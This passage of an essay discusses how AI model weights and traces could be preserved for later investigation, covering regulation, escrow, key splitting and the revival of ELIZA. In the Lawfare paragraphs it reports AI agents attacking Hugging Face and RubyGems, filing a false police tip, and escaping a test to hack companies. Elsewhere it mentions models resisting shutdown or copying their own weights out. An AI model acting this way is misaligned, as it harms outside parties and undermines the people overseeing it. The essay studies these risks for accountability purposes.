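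These duties have not yet started. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Systems on the market before the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the Act would probably not have required anyone to keep records of the hospital model's advice in 2025.

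Other laws may lead companies to keep more. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and allows up to 25 years for claims about injuries that are slow to appear. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include a model, but only if the company still has it. In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. This duty could protect the weights when a company expects a dispute, but it would not help a patient who first learns of a missed tumour years after the company deleted the model.

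Rules about keeping records also don't help if the model never wrote its reasoning down. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinize. They begin with the Hugging Face attack, which they call a conspiracy, and then describe similar cases: OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, agents from Anthropic submitted a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies.

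Calling the attack a "conspiracy" raises questions about intent, because in law conspiracy normally depends on what people knew and agreed to do. A court would be more likely to ask these questions about a company than about its software, but what the software was trying to do could still matter to the case. For the Hugging Face attack, the evidence of what the software was trying to do came largely from the traces. If a model writes as little as Astra does, its developer could preserve the weights perfectly and still have no such record. Resampling could show how often the model attacks in similar circumstances, which is useful evidence about whether it was safe to deploy, but it couldn't replace a note the model wrote during the attack.

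### Who should hold the weights

Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz suggests a commitment that someone else will take over the weights if the company fails while they are still too dangerous to release. TIME quotes Altman as writing that if OpenAI gets things badly wrong it should fail, and that other companies would go on serving customers. Those companies would have their own models, but not OpenAI's weights. In a bankruptcy, the weights would be an asset to sell, and it isn't clear that a promise in a blog post would bind the buyer.

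Businesses already use escrow agreements to partly solve this problem for ordinary software. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. A hospital could ask for similar terms for a model, perhaps with release only to a court-appointed expert. A small customer probably couldn't persuade a large AI developer to agree, but a national health service might.

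An outside custodian could also run the model for people with a good reason to use it. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Mowshowitz says a company must keep each old model compatible with its current systems, and either leave it running or start it on request, which is slow. A slow start would matter little to a reviewer examining a trace twenty years after it was written. Archival access is therefore much cheaper than public access, though it would still need engineers.

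Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that some weights should not survive. In *On model weight preservation*, he accepts that researchers lose something when old models disappear, and he takes the possible welfare of models seriously. He finds the commercial case for keeping popular models understandable, although he considers users' attachment to GPT-4o misguided. He rejects keeping weights so that models won't resist shutdown, because he thinks a company that fears angering a model should not have deployed it.

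Häggström's main objection concerns a model that turns out, months after release, to be extremely good at something like designing biological weapons. Its developer would need to shut it down quickly. If the developer kept the weights, a thief might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out of the developer's systems. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights in such a case, and that it should not have made the promise if such a case is plausible.

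Häggström's objection to an unconditional promise is a good one, but he doesn't discuss what deletion would lose. The models most likely to be dangerous are also the ones whose conduct people will most want to investigate. If OpenAI had deleted HPIM in July 2026, nobody could ever test how it would have behaved under different circumstances. OpenAI instead encrypted it and cut off access, which left that possibility open. A commenter on Häggström's article suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, where safety researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. Five years might be long enough for an inquiry. That would not help the reviewer in 2045, but researchers could use the time to run the most important tests and store the results.

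Encryption can also reduce the risk of theft without making one company's survival essential. The custodian encrypts the weights and divides the key among several organisations, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the key is a number *S*, the custodian picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *S* + *ax* + *bx*²

using remainders after division by a large prime number. Five organisations receive *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3), *f*(4) and *f*(5). Any three of these values determine the curve, and so reveal *S*, but two values leave every possible key equally likely.

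Suppose each organisation has a 20% chance of losing its value over thirty years and a 5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least three values survive is about 94%, compared with 80% if one organisation held the whole key. The chance that at least three leak is about 0.1%, compared with 5%. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so many libraries could hold copies of it. But a thief could also take a copy and wait for somebody to find a flaw in the encryption.

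### How a team revived ELIZA

People may no longer be able to run a program even if its files have been preserved. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, often called the first chatbot, ran in the 1960s on an IBM 7094 at MIT. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got the original working again.

For about fifty years, most people who knew ELIZA knew it through copies. The programmer Bernie Cosell wrote a version in Lisp that spread through early computer networks, and people came to believe that the original had been in Lisp too. In 2021, Jeff Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code, written in a different language called MAD-SLIP, among the papers of ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum.

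The program and its supporting code came to about 2,600 lines, mostly without comments. Text-recognition software worked poorly on the faded ink and odd abbreviations, so two members of the team typed most of the code in by hand. They didn't need a real IBM 7094 because David Pitts had already written an emulator and had it running the machine's operating system by the early 2000s.

Several functions that ELIZA needed were missing. The team rewrote one with the help of a related version of the language. Another, called LETTER, appeared in neither the archive nor the manuals. The team inferred from its use in the rest of the program that it sorted characters into 14 categories, and wrote a replacement. ELIZA then started and prompted the user for a problem, but crashed after the first reply because of a missing zero. The program was able to hold a conversation again on 21 December 2024.

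To check the result, the team typed in the user's lines from a conversation that Weizenbaum had published in 1966. ELIZA gave the published replies in all but two places. The printout was of a slightly different version that lacked some features, so ELIZA answered "He says I'm depressed much of the time" with "PRE 5:$5:$ 5QZ5QZ". Someone who had only this version might have concluded that ELIZA wrote gibberish. A reader who runs an old trace through the wrong version of a model could make the same mistake.

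Running the program also revealed a fault that would have been very hard to find by reading the code. ELIZA crashes if a user types a number, as in "you are 999 today". The team did not fix the crash, to preserve the original. About 96% of the code they ran was exactly as they had found it, and they documented the rest.

The same folder held many previously unseen conversations with ELIZA. Researchers could read them when they opened the box, three years before they got the program running, but they needed the working program to see how ELIZA would respond to new input. Weizenbaum had edited many of these conversations by hand, so a working ELIZA may also help show which words the program produced.

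### Reviving a large neural network

A large language model would be easier to revive than ELIZA in some respects. Its weights are already digital, and hashes can show whether a copy is exact. Its calculations are mostly multiplication and addition in patterns that textbooks describe. Many thousands of people know how to program such a model today, while very few knew MAD-SLIP in 2021.

But if an archive lost one layer of a model's weights, nobody could calculate the original numbers from the remaining layers. The team could work out what LETTER did because people had written the surrounding code for a purpose. Weights also couldn't survive by accident on paper, as Weizenbaum's code did, because printing 2 terabytes of them at 3,000 characters a page would take more than a billion pages.

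Disks fail, so an archive has to keep several copies of the weights in different places and move them to new equipment every few years. It also has to check the copies for errors, because changing a single bit in one common two-byte format can turn a weight of 0.01 into a number with 37 digits. Comparing hashes would expose the damage, and the archive could repair it from a second copy, but only if somebody checked before that copy failed too.

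The software is a greater worry than the storage. A model's code usually depends on a general machine-learning library, which depends on the chip maker's software, which works only with certain chips. Within twenty years, most of these pieces will have changed or disappeared. Emulating the old chips would be much harder than emulating an IBM 7094, partly because chip makers don't publish full details of how their chips work. Writing new code that does the same arithmetic on new machines would probably be easier.

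Developers could prepare for this by storing a reference program that performs each step in the simplest way, without optimizing for a particular chip. It would run slowly, but a replay doesn't need much speed. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token needs roughly 2 trillion calculations per token. A computer that does a trillion calculations a second would take a little over two hours to replay a 4,000-token trace.

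Generating new text on the same machine could take far longer. In a replay, the computer can process all the tokens together and read each weight from the disk once, which takes about seven minutes for 2 terabytes at 5 gigabytes a second. To generate text, it has to read the weights again for every token unless they fit in memory, so 4,000 tokens would take more than eighteen days. A small archive in 2045 might therefore manage replays but need outside help to generate new text, although computers will probably be faster by then.

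The later team will also need a way to check that the restored model behaves like the original. ELIZA's errors were obvious because the program crashed or printed nonsense, but a language model with one wrong setting may still write fluent text that differs slightly from the original's. ELIZA's restorers could compare its output with the 1966 conversation. For a language model, the developer could store a few hundred prompts and replies, along with the probability the model gave each token. A later team could replay them and look for differences too large to come from rounding.

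Expertise may be the hardest thing to store. One member of the ELIZA team had written a library for the SLIP language, another had spent years on a careful modern copy of the program, and the group thanks two people for their deep knowledge of the original operating system. A closed model's peculiarities may be known only to a few engineers at one company, who will have moved on long before 2045. Every few years, a developer could give the archive to people who never worked on the model and ask them to start it, to find out what the developer forgot to write down.
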